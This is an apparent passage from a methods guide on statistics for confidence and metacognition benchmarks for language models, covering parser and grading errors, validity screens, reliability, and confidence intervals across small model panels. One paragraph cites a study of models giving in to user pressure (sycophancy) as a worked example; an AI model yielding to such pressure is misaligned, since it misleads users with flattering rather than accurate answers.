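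For the next round, Oliveira planned to draw the penalty thresholds from a short published list by a fixed formula, lock them before scoring, and disclose them once the leaderboard closed. This would stop him from tuning them to the new results. He also planned a panel of at least 20 models. The predictions about correlations between tasks would be most convincing if tested on the models that were not used to design the first version.

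## Checking the task scores before correlating them

A correlation across eight models depends on only eight pairs of scores, so one faulty score can change it a lot. Software can introduce faults when it extracts the answer and confidence from a model's reply, or when it marks the answer. A model may also give responses that barely vary, or make too few errors to score. It is best to check for these problems in that order and estimate reliability last, because each step uses the results of the one before.

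### Extracting answers and confidence

Models reply in text, so a program called a parser has to find the answer and the confidence rating. For the Profile Atlas, Cacioli used a parser that looked first for the word "Confidence" followed by a number, and then for any whole number from 0 to 100. If it found neither, it entered 50. It did this for 985 of about 47,000 responses, and 980 of those came from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, which answered 1,500 questions.

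The first version of the Atlas treated these 50s as real ratings. As a result, GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.530, barely above chance, and its confidence varied more than any other model's. Cacioli interpreted these results as a distinct kind of monitoring failure. But the model never itself states a confidence of 50, so the false ratings were easy to identify. Without them, its AUROC is 0.800, and Cacioli has withdrawn the interpretation.

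The size of the effect follows from how AUROC is calculated. About 65% of the ratings were defaults, so both ratings were real in about 12% of the pairs of right and wrong answers. Two defaults tie and count as 0.5. A single default is almost always the lower rating, because models rarely give ratings below 50, so the pair counts as 1 if the default belongs to the wrong answer and 0 if it belongs to the right one. If defaults are equally common among right and wrong answers, pairs with at least one default average 0.5. The expected AUROC is therefore 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.54, very close to the published figure.

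Removing the defaults does not fully fix the score. The parser failed on 59% of the natural science questions and 74% of the factual recall questions, so the remaining 518 responses are not a random sample. Cacioli still reports the model's overall AUROC but advises against interpreting its scores by subject. For a small panel, rerunning the model with a prompt it follows would be safer.

Other parsing errors affect the scores less. DeepSeek-R1's output includes its reasoning, and the parser sometimes took a confidence rating from the reasoning instead of from the final answer. The two ratings differ on 82 questions, but using the final ones only changes the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.766.

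Defaults caused a worse error in the Monitoring Battery. One of its six tracks has 72 free-text questions, and DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of them. The software recorded each of these as a wrong answer that the model had kept and bet on. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, reported a correlation of −0.80 between R1 keeping an answer and that answer being correct. The first version of the Atlas described this as catastrophic inversion, meaning that R1 kept its wrong answers and withdrew its right ones.

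On the other 452 questions, R1 made six errors and withdrew all six. Adding the 71 answers falsely counted as errors makes 77, of which R1 seemed to withdraw only 8%, compared with 95% of its right answers, for a withdraw delta of −0.87. Cacioli (2026) corrected the mistake and retracted the claim in *Screen Before You Interpret*. R1 withdraws nearly everything, and six errors are too few to tell whether its withdrawals are related to correctness.

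Cacioli now excludes declined questions and values the software filled in before scoring, and recommends publishing the number of exclusions for each model. In CogBattery, Hou and colleagues count an invalid answer as wrong but leave out an invalid confidence report. This seems right, because a refusal can reasonably lower an accuracy score but doesn't show how sure the model was of an answer.

### Marking the answers

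Grading errors do extra harm in a confidence benchmark. If the software marks a right answer wrong, the model's accuracy score drops and its justified confidence also counts as overconfidence.

The battery's free-text track had this problem too. The software compared each answer with the key as text, so it rejected "(1+√5)/2" where the key was "golden ratio" and accepted 2.7141 where the key was 2.7183. Cacioli found that 83 of the track's 168 supposed errors were correct answers in a different notation, and that models had kept 80 of them. A stricter regrade still found 73. Some keys, such as the value of the Hubble constant, were also open to dispute. Cacioli dropped the track from the main analysis.

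The track was also the battery's only test of deciding beforehand whether to answer. Cacioli reported a correlation of 0.17 between scores on this track and scores for judging answers afterwards. That figure relies on faulty marks, so it cannot be used as evidence until someone regrades the track.

In the Probe, two of Gemini 2.5 Flash's four errors on T4-CR are string-matching failures. Flash named "Robert B. Laughlin" as a winner of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics, but the key had no middle initial. It also named "Lord Ismay" as the first NATO Secretary-General, where the key had "Hastings Ismay". Oliveira notes both failures but leaves the score unchanged. A third error is debatable, since Flash answered that the Hawaiian alphabet has 12 letters, which is correct if the glottal stop sign isn't counted.

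Flash gave both mismarked answers a confidence of 100. With 12 questions, each such answer is worth 100/12 = 8.3 points, so correct marking would raise Flash's T4-CR score from 41 to about 58. The gap between its T1-CC and T4-CR scores would shrink from 47 points to 30. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two tasks would change from −0.52 to −0.31, assuming no other model lost marks in the same way.

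Cacioli recommends software that allows for differences in notation, followed by a manual check. The person checking should not see the confidence ratings and should check every model's answers, not just the surprising ones.

### Responses that barely vary

A model that gives the same response to every question gets an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the reason. In CogBattery's wagering task, models judge whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each judgement. Hou and colleagues found that 37 of the 54 models never varied their bet. Of these, 29 always bet one sweet and eight always bet two. Some of these models were good at the grammar task itself. Gemma 3 27B, for example, classified 86.7% of the strings correctly but always bet one sweet.

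This could mean that most models have no sense of when they are right, or that they are cautious. Hou and colleagues tested another explanation by rerunning 51 of the models with the wagers labelled A and B, once with A as the low wager and once with A as the high one. A model that always prefers the low wager should switch letters when the labels swap. But 30 of the 51 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, and only seven switched letters to keep the same amount at least 80% of the time. Many of the constant wagers therefore reflected a preference for a label.

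This problem affects any correlation with the task, because 37 of the 54 models score exactly 0.5 and only the other 17 can differ. Randomising the labels would be a simple precaution for any task with two response options, such as keep and withdraw.

Confidence ratings vary only slightly more. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on three sets of questions and found that each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Yet the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so very concentrated ratings can still be informative. For every model, a scale from 0 to 20 gave slightly better metacognitive efficiency than one from 0 to 100. On the Probe's T4-CR, by contrast, three of the eight models gave the same rating to all 12 questions, so their AUROC would be exactly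 0.5. Flash nearly gave the same rating throughout.

A low AUROC does not reveal which of these patterns caused it. Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with people who answer "true" to every question on a personality test, so they check for such patterns before interpreting the results. Cacioli adapted this idea into a screen for keep-or-withdraw responses:

| Measure | Problem it detects | Invalid if |
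|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers kept | The model keeps almost everything | At least 0.95, with the lower end of its 95% interval above 0.90 |
| Share of right answers withdrawn | The model withdraws too much | At least 0.50, with the lower end of its interval above 0.40 |
| Withdraw delta | The model withdraws right answers more than wrong ones | Below 0, with its whole interval below 0 |

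A model is Valid only if it passes all three checks and the whole interval for its withdraw delta is above 0. Cacioli added the last condition after simulations in which about half of the models that kept 80% of their answers at random passed the earlier rules. A model that crosses none of the thresholds but has fewer than ten right or fewer than ten wrong answers is Uncertifiable. The rest are Indeterminate.

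The screen classifies 15 of the battery's 20 models as Valid, four as Indeterminate, and DeepSeek-R1 as Invalid because it withdraws so many right answers. Two of the Indeterminate models kept nearly all of their wrong answers (23 of 24 and 26 of 27), but gave too few wrong answers to confirm the pattern. The other two show no clear pattern and no detectable link between withdrawing an answer and the answer being wrong. Cacioli settled several of the screen's rules on the same data, so these results describe the models but do not validate the screen.

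Applying the screen to ratings from 0 to 100 requires a cut point between high and low confidence, and the result depends heavily on which one is chosen. With a cut point of 50, 24 of the 33 Atlas models are Invalid because almost all their ratings are above 50. With cut points between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 are Valid. Cacioli recommends choosing one cut point in advance, ideally the threshold a company would use in practice.

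Researchers should not automatically drop a model that fails the screen. If the model rates everything at 100 under a well-designed prompt, its ratings are uninformative and an AUROC of 0.5 is the right score. Removing such models would also narrow the range of scores and make correlations harder to detect. If the failure instead comes from the labels or the software, researchers should fix the task and retest every model.

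### Counting errors

AUROC averages over pairs of right and wrong answers, so each of a model's n errors has a weight of 1/n, however many questions the model answered. Changing the confidence of one error can shift the AUROC by at most 0.05 if the model made 20 errors, but by up to 0.33 if it made three.

The Atlas has 1,500 questions per model, but when Cacioli divided them into six subject groups, the median number of errors per model and group was only 20. The minimum was two, and 28 of the 198 combinations had fewer than ten. More than a third of the 95% intervals were wider than 0.25. GLM-5 seemed to have unusually good monitoring in the humanities, with an AUROC of 0.818, but it made only three errors there.

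The screen needs more errors than that to confirm that a model keeps nearly everything. It needs at least 35 if the model keeps all its errors, and 139 if it keeps 95% of them. Ten of the battery's 20 models made fewer than 35. A model that is right 95% of the time would need to answer 700 questions to make 35 errors and 2,780 to make 139. When Cacioli ran the screen on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got the same result at least 90% of the time.

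Benchmark builders should therefore choose the number of questions based on how many errors they expect. This gets more difficult as models improve, and the best models will usually have the least certain scores. Harder questions help more than extra questions of the same difficulty. The Probe has very few errors, since Flash made four on T4-CR, or two when its answers are marked correctly.

### Four things called reliability

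Once the scores are free of obvious faults, the remaining step is to check how reproducible they are. Researchers use "reliability" for at least four different checks.

| Check | What changes between measurements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical reruns | Only chance variation in the model's output | Probe: 1.00 for some models, 0.93 for others |
| Item halves | The questions, within one test | Atlas: 0.87 for overall AUROC |
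| Parallel forms | The questions or the wording, between two versions of a test | Two samples of exam questions: 0.88 |
| Agreement among people | The person | Probe: 0.00 to 0.66 |

Identical runs can give different results because of random sampling, small rounding differences in the computation, or unannounced changes that a company makes to a model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends repeating runs even when the temperature setting, which controls randomness, is zero. When GLM-5 was given the same 598 questions three months later at temperature zero, its marks agreed 98.5% of the time, but its confidence ratings correlated at only 0.71 and its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759.

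Oliveira reports a rerun correlation of 1.00 for the Probe's deterministic models, whose outputs matched exactly, and 0.929 for the others. Deterministic models will get 1.00 on any test, even one where a single lucky question decides the ranking. The rerun correlation doesn't show whether another 24 questions would rank the models the same way. Oliveira describes it as a check on code stability and acknowledges that the reruns are not parallel forms.

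Oliveira also reports Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, for the right and wrong answers that 69 people gave to a set of 30 questions. It is 0.66 for T4-CR, 0.13 for T2-EV, 0.04 for T3-KB, 0.02 for T1-CC and 0.00 for T5-RCV. Oliveira attributes the low values to ambiguous marking rules, but people also differ in what they know. If half of them know an answer, two people chosen at random will agree about half the time, however clear the rule. Alpha is high when everyone finds the same questions easy and the same ones hard, which has little to do with whether the task gives reproducible scores for models. T4-CR's high alpha and T1-CC's low one are therefore not evidence of how reliable those tasks' model scores are.

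The eight models' published scores on T1-CC have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The average correlation on this task is about 0.57. With 24 questions, a correlation of that size has a standard error of roughly 0.14, or 7 points on the Probe's scale. The spread between models is thus no larger than the expected error in a single score. Because all the models answered the same questions, they share some of this error, so the task may be more reliable than this comparison suggests. But GLM-5's score also depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Its score of 78 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.56, the fourth highest of the eight, while its rank correlation is 0.12, the lowest.

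Comparing the 13 April and 16 April versions of T2-EV is the closest thing the Probe has to a parallel-forms test. The published averages imply that Gemma 3 27B fell from 88 to 77 and Flash rose from 74 to 86. Across the eight models, the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.29. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but the low correlation casts some doubt on the task's reliability.

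Larger studies have had better results. Twenty models answered the Atlas questions and another 500 questions, both drawn from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. The two samples shared only 71 questions, and Cacioli found that the models' AUROCs on them correlated at 0.88. However, both samples used the same prompt, and changing the format can matter more than changing the questions. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that most models answered reworded tests of sexism, racism and morality about as consistently as people do, but were less consistent when the answer options appeared in reverse order.

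### Item halves and the Spearman–Brown correction

Splitting the questions into halves is the easiest of these checks because it needs no new data. The researcher divides the questions at random, scores every model on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores across models. Repeating this with many random splits keeps the result from depending on a single split.

The result underestimates the reliability of the full test, because each half has only half the questions. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. Suppose that each half-score is a true score plus an independent error, that its variance is 1, and that the halves correlate at r. The true part then has a variance of r and the error a variance of 1 − r. Adding the halves together doubles the true part, which multiplies its variance by four. The two errors partly cancel, so their variance only doubles. The true share of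 the total variance is:

reliability = 4r / (4r + 2(1 − r)) = 2r / (1 + r)

*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) applies the correction only when r is positive and otherwise treats the reliability as undefined. For the Atlas, the formula gives:

| Score | Correlation between halves | Full-length reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC | 0.868 | 0.93 |
| Applied subjects minus formal reasoning and natural science | 0.249 | 0.40 |
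| A model's profile across six subject groups | 0.157 | 0.27 |

The overall score is reliable, but the subject contrast is too unreliable to rank models. Its average across the 33 models was still positive in both halves of all 50 splits. Subtracting one score from another removes much of what they share and keeps the errors of both. The gap between two Probe tasks has the same problem.

A longer test would be more reliable. Making a test k times as long with similar questions changes its reliability from R to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). Raising the contrast's reliability from 0.40 to 0.80 would take six times as many questions, or 9,000 per model.

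Reliability also depends on how much the models in the panel differ. AUROCs in the Atlas range from 0.498 to 0.806, and large differences are easy to reproduce. If the true scores were half as spread out, with the same amount of error, a reliability of 0.93 would fall to 0.77. A builder who tests only leading models should therefore estimate reliability on that panel rather than use a figure from a more varied one.

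High reliability within one test does not guarantee stability over time. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) examined 17 measures in people and found very high split-half reliability for all of them, but poor reliability between sessions for most. CogBattery's reliabilities, calculated from split halves or alternate forms, range from 0.869 to 0.999 for 12 of its 13 tasks, but wagering reaches only 0.515.

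### How unreliable scores weaken correlations

Random error makes two tasks look less related than they are. Suppose that each observed score is a true score plus an error, and that the errors are independent of the true scores and of each other. The errors then add nothing to the covariance between the tasks, but they do increase the variance of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so it shrinks. Since reliability is the true share of the variance, each true standard deviation equals the observed one times the square root of the reliability. This gives the attenuation formula, which Charles Spearman published in 1904:

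observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If two tasks have a true correlation of 0.80 and reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.40, like the Atlas's overall score and its subject contrast, the expected correlation between their scores is 0.80 × √(0.93 × 0.40) = 0.49. A builder who had set 0.50 as the minimum for agreement between tasks would tend to reject a strong relation. Testing more models would reduce the uncertainty around 0.49 but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 0.80. Low reliability can also help a builder who wants to show that two tasks measure different things, because unreliable tasks will seem to do so even if they measure the same thing.

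In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) studied this problem in tests of people's ability to ignore distractions. Across 24 tasks, the noise in individual trials was about eight times as large as the differences between people. In a simulated example with typical values, a true correlation of 0.78 appeared as 0.33. They explain that the number of trials determines how far correlations shrink on average, while the number of people determines how much they vary by chance. In a model benchmark, questions correspond to trials and models to people.

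Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities reverses the formula and gives the true correlation if all three numbers are exact. An error in any of them carries over to the result, and dividing by a small number magnifies it. When Rouder and colleagues simulated a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10.1% were above 1, the maximum possible for a correlation.

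The usual confidence interval for a corrected correlation is calculated as if the reliabilities were known. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives a formula that includes their uncertainty. In the example above, with eight models and reliabilities estimated from two halves, the corrected correlation is 0.80. The usual interval runs from −0.13 to 1, and Moss's runs from −0.44 to 1. Both intervals include zero, but they are only rough guides because both formulas assume large samples.

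*A standard for test reliability in group research* points out that in research on people, adding participants can compensate for the effect of low reliability on a significance test. A benchmark builder who has run out of models can add questions instead. The builder can also report the uncorrected correlation, both reliabilities, and the highest correlation those reliabilities allow. With reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.40, even a perfect relation would on average produce a correlation of only 0.61.

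## Putting confidence intervals on correlations across few models

Even if the tasks are very reliable, a different set of eight models would give a different correlation, and a confidence interval estimates how different it might be. If a researcher drew many sets of eight models and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true correlation. The usual formulas treat the models as independent draws from a larger population, which is optimistic because models from one developer tend to resemble one another.

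### The Fisher interval, step by step

Oliveira compares the mean of four Probe tasks with MMLU, which serves here as a measure of general capability. He uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between the models' ranks on the two measures. If there are no ties, it depends only on d, the difference between a model's two ranks:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

The eight squared differences add up to 30, so r = 1 − 180/504 = 0.643.

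An interval of r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is misleading for a strong positive correlation across few models, because estimates don't spread evenly around the true value. They can fall far below it but only a little above it. The standard error of a Pearson correlation is roughly (1 − ρ²)/√(N − 3), where ρ is the true correlation. Substituting 0.643 for ρ gives an interval from 0.13 to 1.16. The upper limit is impossible, and the uneven spread makes the lower limit misleading.

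Ronald Fisher's solution was to stretch the scale near 1 and −1 with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, atanh. The slope of this function is 1/(1 − r²), which cancels the factor 1 − ρ² in the standard error. On the new scale the standard error is therefore about 1/√(N − 3), whatever the true correlation. For the Probe:

1. Transform the correlation: z = ½ ln((1 + 0.643)/(1 − 0.643)) = 0.763.
2. Compute the standard error: 1/√(8 − 3) = 0.447.
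3. Go 1.96 standard errors each way: 0.763 ± 0.877, or −0.113 to 1.640.
4. Convert both limits back with the hyperbolic tangent: −0.11 to 0.93.

This matches the interval Oliveira reports. He labels the result null because the interval includes zero, but it also includes 0.90, so the data from the eight models are compatible with both no correlation with MMLU and a very strong one.

The formula assumes that the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution. Kazemi and Jafari (2014), in *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient*, found that Fisher's intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time when this assumption held, but less often when extreme values were more common. Humphreys, Puth and colleagues (2018), in *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic*, simulated samples of only ten normally distributed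 observations and found that the intervals contained the true value 95% to 96% of the time. A small panel is therefore not a problem for the formula in itself, but eight scores are too few to tell whether the distribution is normal.

### A standard error for rank correlations

Oliveira's interval uses the standard error for a Pearson correlation, although his correlation is between ranks. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, propose a different one for ranks:

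standard error = √((1 + r²/2)/(N − 3))

For the Probe, the standard error is √(1.207/5) = 0.491 instead of 0.447. The limits on the transformed scale become −0.200 and 1.726, and transforming them back gives an interval for the correlation from −0.20 to 0.94.

The two formulas agree when the correlation is zero. As it grows, a rank correlation varies more from sample to sample than Fisher's formula predicts, and the r²/2 term corrects for this. Bonett and Wright tested the correction against an older one that replaces 1/(N − 3) with 1.06/(N − 3). With 20 observations and a true correlation of 0.9, the older intervals contained the true value 92.4% of the time and the new ones 95.1%. Their formula is valid even when the scores are not normal, as long as some order-preserving transformation would make them normal. But their smallest simulated sample was 20, so the formula's accuracy with eight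 models is less certain.

One can also keep Bonett and Wright's standard error but skip the transformation. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) advises against this, because untransformed intervals were less accurate in some small samples with strong correlations.

### What each panel size can detect

If the observed correlation across N models is zero, the limits of Fisher's 95% confidence interval are ±tanh(1.96/√(N − 3)). A positive correlation must exceed the upper limit for its own interval to exclude zero, because all intervals for a given N have the same width on Fisher's transformed scale.

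Power is the probability that the interval excludes zero when the true correlation is ρ. It is approximately Φ(√(N − 3) × atanh ρ − 1.96), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table's values also include the small chance that the whole interval falls on the wrong side of zero.

| N | Interval around zero | Smallest correlation that excludes zero | Power, true 0.3 | Power, true 0.5 | Power, true 0.7 |
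|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.88 to 0.88 | 0.88 | 7% | 12% | 23% |
| 8 | −0.70 to 0.70 | 0.70 | 11% | 23% | 49% |
| 12 | −0.57 to 0.57 | 0.57 | 15% | 38% | 74% |
| 20 | −0.44 to 0.44 | 0.44 | 25% | 62% | 95% |
| 40 | −0.31 to 0.31 | 0.31 | 47% | 92% | over 99% |
| 54 | −0.27 to 0.27 | 0.27 | 60% | 98% | over 99% |

These figures are for Pearson correlations, and the approximation slightly underestimates power for small panels. With ten observations, it gives power of 31% and 63% for true correlations of 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 34% and 69% in simulations by Humphreys and colleagues. Either way, a panel of eight will miss a true correlation of 0.5 about three times in four.

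A quick way to plan the sample size is to divide 8 by the square of the expected correlation, which gives at least 80% power. This works out to 17 models for a correlation of 0.7, 32 for 0.5 and 89 for 0.3. *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from MRC CBU, a psychology research unit in Cambridge, credits the rule to Dunlap and Myers.

When power is low, a non-significant result is nearly uninformative. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that already accept most statements as true have less room to give in to a user's pressure. The correlation across six models was −0.16 (p = 0.77), which Jittham calls "only suggestive support". The Fisher interval runs from −0.86 to 0.75, so the result doesn't support the idea or its opposite.

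### Exact permutation tests

A permutation test of whether two tasks are related doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. If the tasks are unrelated, every matching of the scores on one task to the scores on the other is equally likely. Eight models allow 8! = 40,320 matchings, few enough to try them all. The p-value is the share of matchings whose correlation is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For the Probe's correlation of 0.643 with MMLU, the p-value is about 0.10.

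The smallest possible p-value without ties is 2/N!, because only the identical order and its exact reverse give a perfect rank correlation. For four models this is 2/24 = 0.083, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. For five models the minimum is 2/120 = 0.017, but only a perfect correlation is significant. If the two rankings differ by a single swap of neighbours, the correlation is 0.90 and the p-value is 10/120 = 0.083. For eight models the minimum is 0.00005, which is too small to matter in practice.

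With eight models, a rank correlation must reach 0.738 to be significant at the 5% level in the exact test. Fisher's interval formula puts this threshold too low, at 0.70, and Bonett and Wright's puts it a little too high, at 0.76. A rank correlation of 0.714 would therefore have a Fisher interval that excludes zero but an exact p-value of about 0.058. For ranks in a panel this small, the exact test is better for testing against zero, and Bonett and Wright's formula is safer for the interval.

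Twenty models have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, so researchers use a random sample of them. With N random shuffles, the usual p-value can't be lower than 1/(N + 1). *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026), which predicts how well image classifiers will work on new data, reports permutation p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for correlations across 44 chest X-ray models. The stated 10,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value below about 10⁻⁴, so the reported values must come from some other calculation. These correlations are above 0.84, and the conclusion would be the same with the correct p-values.

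This kind of permutation test only checks whether the correlation is zero, so a benchmark builder who has set any other threshold still needs a confidence interval.

### Why bootstrapping eight models misleads

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The researcher draws eight models from the panel with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the correlation. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations form the percentile interval. It seems attractive for benchmark scores because it doesn't assume a particular distribution.

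The bootstrap assumes that the panel resembles the population the models came from, and eight models represent any population poorly. Each resample leaves out a given model with probability (7/8)⁸ = 0.34. On average, a resample contains only 5.25 different models, and 61% of resamples contain five or fewer. The interval therefore reflects many correlations across about five models, some counted more than once. Drawing ten thousand resamples makes the limits look precise but adds no models beyond the original eight.

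How much harm this does depends on the data and the type of bootstrap. Humphreys and colleagues tested the BCa bootstrap, which corrects for bias and skew, on normally distributed data. With ten observations, its 95% intervals covered the true value 92% to 96% of the time, only slightly worse than Fisher's. Results are worse for counts and other discrete data. In *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015), bootstrap intervals for rank correlations approached the intended coverage only with about 50 or more observations. With ten observations and true correlations up to 0.5, the average interval was wider than 1 in nearly every case.

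Percentile bootstrap intervals can be too narrow even in much larger samples. In a study of up to 300 manuscripts, Georgantas (2026, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*) replaced them with bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) intervals after a simulation showed that the percentile intervals contained the true value too rarely.

The choice of interval matters less with about 28 models. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a correlation of −0.42 between general capability and the quality of long-range forecasts across 28 language models, with a bootstrap interval from −0.72 to −0.02. Bonett and Wright's formula gives −0.69 to −0.04. With only eight models, a benchmark builder who reports a bootstrap interval should at least put the Fisher interval next to it.

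### What a Bayesian prior adds and hides

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which correlations seemed plausible beforehand. If the prior is normal on Fisher's scale, the combined estimate is the average of the prior's centre and the data's estimate, each weighted by its information. The information in the data's estimate is one divided by its squared standard error, which is N − 3, or 5 for eight models.

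This analysis uses three priors for the Probe's correlation with MMLU, along with Fisher's standard error. The sceptical prior is centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the transformed scale. The optimistic prior is centred at a correlation of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Prior | 95% range before the data | Estimate after the data | 95% range after the data | Share of information from the eight models |
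|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 0.64 | −0.11 to 0.93 | 100% |
| Sceptical | −0.75 to 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.23 to 0.79 | 56% |
| Optimistic | 0.06 to 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.17 to 0.77 | 24% |

A sensible prior can improve an estimate from a small panel. Correlations near 0.9 between different tasks are rare, so the sceptical prior lowers the interval's upper limit. It also reduces the risk of being misled by extreme results from eight models.

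The interval under the optimistic prior excludes zero, but it did so before anyone tested a model, and the data hardly changed it. This prior carries 1/0.25² = 16 units of information, as much as a panel of 19 models. A reader who saw only the final interval could mistake it for a finding, without knowing that it rests mostly on an assumption. A builder should therefore publish the range before and after the data, as in the table, and show the result under at least one prior that a critic would choose.

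### Leaving out one model at a time

In a panel of eight, a single unusual model can produce most of a correlation. The simplest check is to recompute the correlation eight times, leaving out a different model each time. On the Probe's published scores, T1-CC and T4-CR correlate at −0.52. Without Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has the highest T1-CC score and the lowest T4-CR score, the correlation is −0.18. Removing any other model leaves it between −0.50 and −0.67. The apparent conflict between the tasks therefore depends mainly on Flash, whose T4-CR score is doubtful because of marking errors and the penalty rule.

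Jittham's data contain a more extreme case. GPT-4.1 accepted 92.5% of statements as true before any pressure, far more than the other five models, and had the lowest rate of giving in. Removing GPT-4.1 changes the correlation from −0.16 to 0.54. Jittham does point out that the relationship depends mainly on this model.

Stable leave-one-out results are less informative than unstable ones. Each recalculation uses seven of the same eight models, so the range of results is weak evidence of what a new panel would show. All eight of the Probe's leave-one-out correlations are negative, but the Fisher interval for the full panel runs from −0.90 to 0.29, which includes positive values. An influential model isn't necessarily faulty. If its scores are correct, it should stay in the main analysis, with the result that excludes it reported alongside.

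### Inflated estimates and ten pairs to choose from

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With eight models, a correlation must be about 0.70 or more for its interval to exclude zero. If the true correlation is 0.50, every significant positive estimate is too high by at least 0.20. The table gives the median of the significant positive estimates, calculated from Fisher's approximation.

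| N | True correlation 0.3 | True correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 54 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

With eight models, statistically significant correlations look almost the same whether the true correlation is 0.3 or 0.5. When the true correlation is 0.3, about one in 25 significant correlations has the wrong sign.

The inflation comes from selecting significant correlations. Across all panels, significant or not, the Pearson correlation is slightly too low on average. Humphreys and colleagues examined a standard correction for this and recommend against it because it makes estimates more variable. With eight models, it would raise an estimate of 0.50 to 0.55. Reporting every correlation with its interval avoids the larger problem of inflation from selection.

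When a benchmark has several tasks, it is easy to select a correlation that arose by chance. Five tasks give ten pairs, and if all five are unrelated, the chance that at least one pair is significant at the 5% level is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. With eight models, the largest of the ten correlations would exceed 0.67 in absolute value about half the time.

The ten correlations among the Probe's published scores range from −0.52 to 0.58, and all of their confidence intervals include zero. The largest, 0.58, is between T3-KB and T4-CR. Five unrelated tasks would produce a larger correlation in roughly three panels out of four. The Probe's tasks may still be related, but chance could easily explain why some pairs correlate positively and others negatively.

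Oliveira reports a correlation of −0.11 between T1-CC and T2-EV across the models and takes it to support his prediction that the two are nearly uncorrelated. The correlation computed from the published scores is 0.44, above the prediction's limit of 0.40. Its confidence interval runs from −0.38 to 0.87, which includes both −0.11 and 0.40, so the data neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

A researcher who wants to search all ten pairs can use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.5%. The smallest significant correlation then rises from 0.70 to 0.85 with eight models and from 0.44 to 0.59 with 20. A researcher who names one pair in advance and tests only that pair can keep the 5% level.

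### How many models are enough

Validity claims usually need more than a correlation that differs from zero. With the earlier thresholds of 0.50 for convergence and 0.40 for distinctness, the observed correlation would have to be:

| N | At least this for the interval to exclude 0.50 | At most this for the interval to exclude 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.89 | −0.42 |
| 20 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
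| 54 | 0.68 | 0.15 |

To find the required panel for any pair of values, take the distance between them on Fisher's scale and solve for N:

N = 3 + (1.96 / (atanh r − atanh r₀))²

Here r is the correlation the builder expects to observe and r₀ is the value the interval must exclude. If the builder expects 0.70 and wants to exclude 0.50, the distance is 0.867 − 0.549 = 0.318, and N is 41. If the builder expects zero and wants to exclude 0.30, the distance is 0.310 and N is 44. Rank correlations require more models when the correlation is strong. With Bonett and Wright's standard error, N rises from 41 to 51 in the first example and stays at 44 in the second.

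These numbers are minimums because they assume that the observed correlation equals the true one. About half of all panels of these sizes would give an estimate on the wrong side of the true value and fail. An 80% chance of success takes about 81 models in the first case and 85 in the second. Many more models are needed when the observed correlation is close to the value to be excluded. An observed correlation of 0.60 needs 189 models to exclude 0.50, so a builder who expects only moderate agreement should choose a lower minimum beforehand or accept an inconclusive result.

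A builder with no threshold in mind can aim for a certain interval width instead. Bonett and Wright calculate that a 95% interval with a total width of 0.3 requires 60 observations for a rank correlation of 0.7, 111 for 0.5 and 149 for 0.3, and few benchmarks could test that many models.

Studies with 27 to 44 models show what can be learned from smaller samples. Across 27 models, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models made worse forecasts of simulated epidemics, with a correlation of −0.62 (interval −0.83 to −0.26). In a comparison series with steady growth, the correlation across 30 models was 0.61 (interval 0.30 to 0.82). The difference between the two correlations was large enough to establish with this few models. One of Mahbub and Biswas's weaker results, a correlation of 0.31 across 44 models, has an interval from 0.02 to 0.56. The interval excludes zero, but the relation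 could still be negligible or fairly strong.

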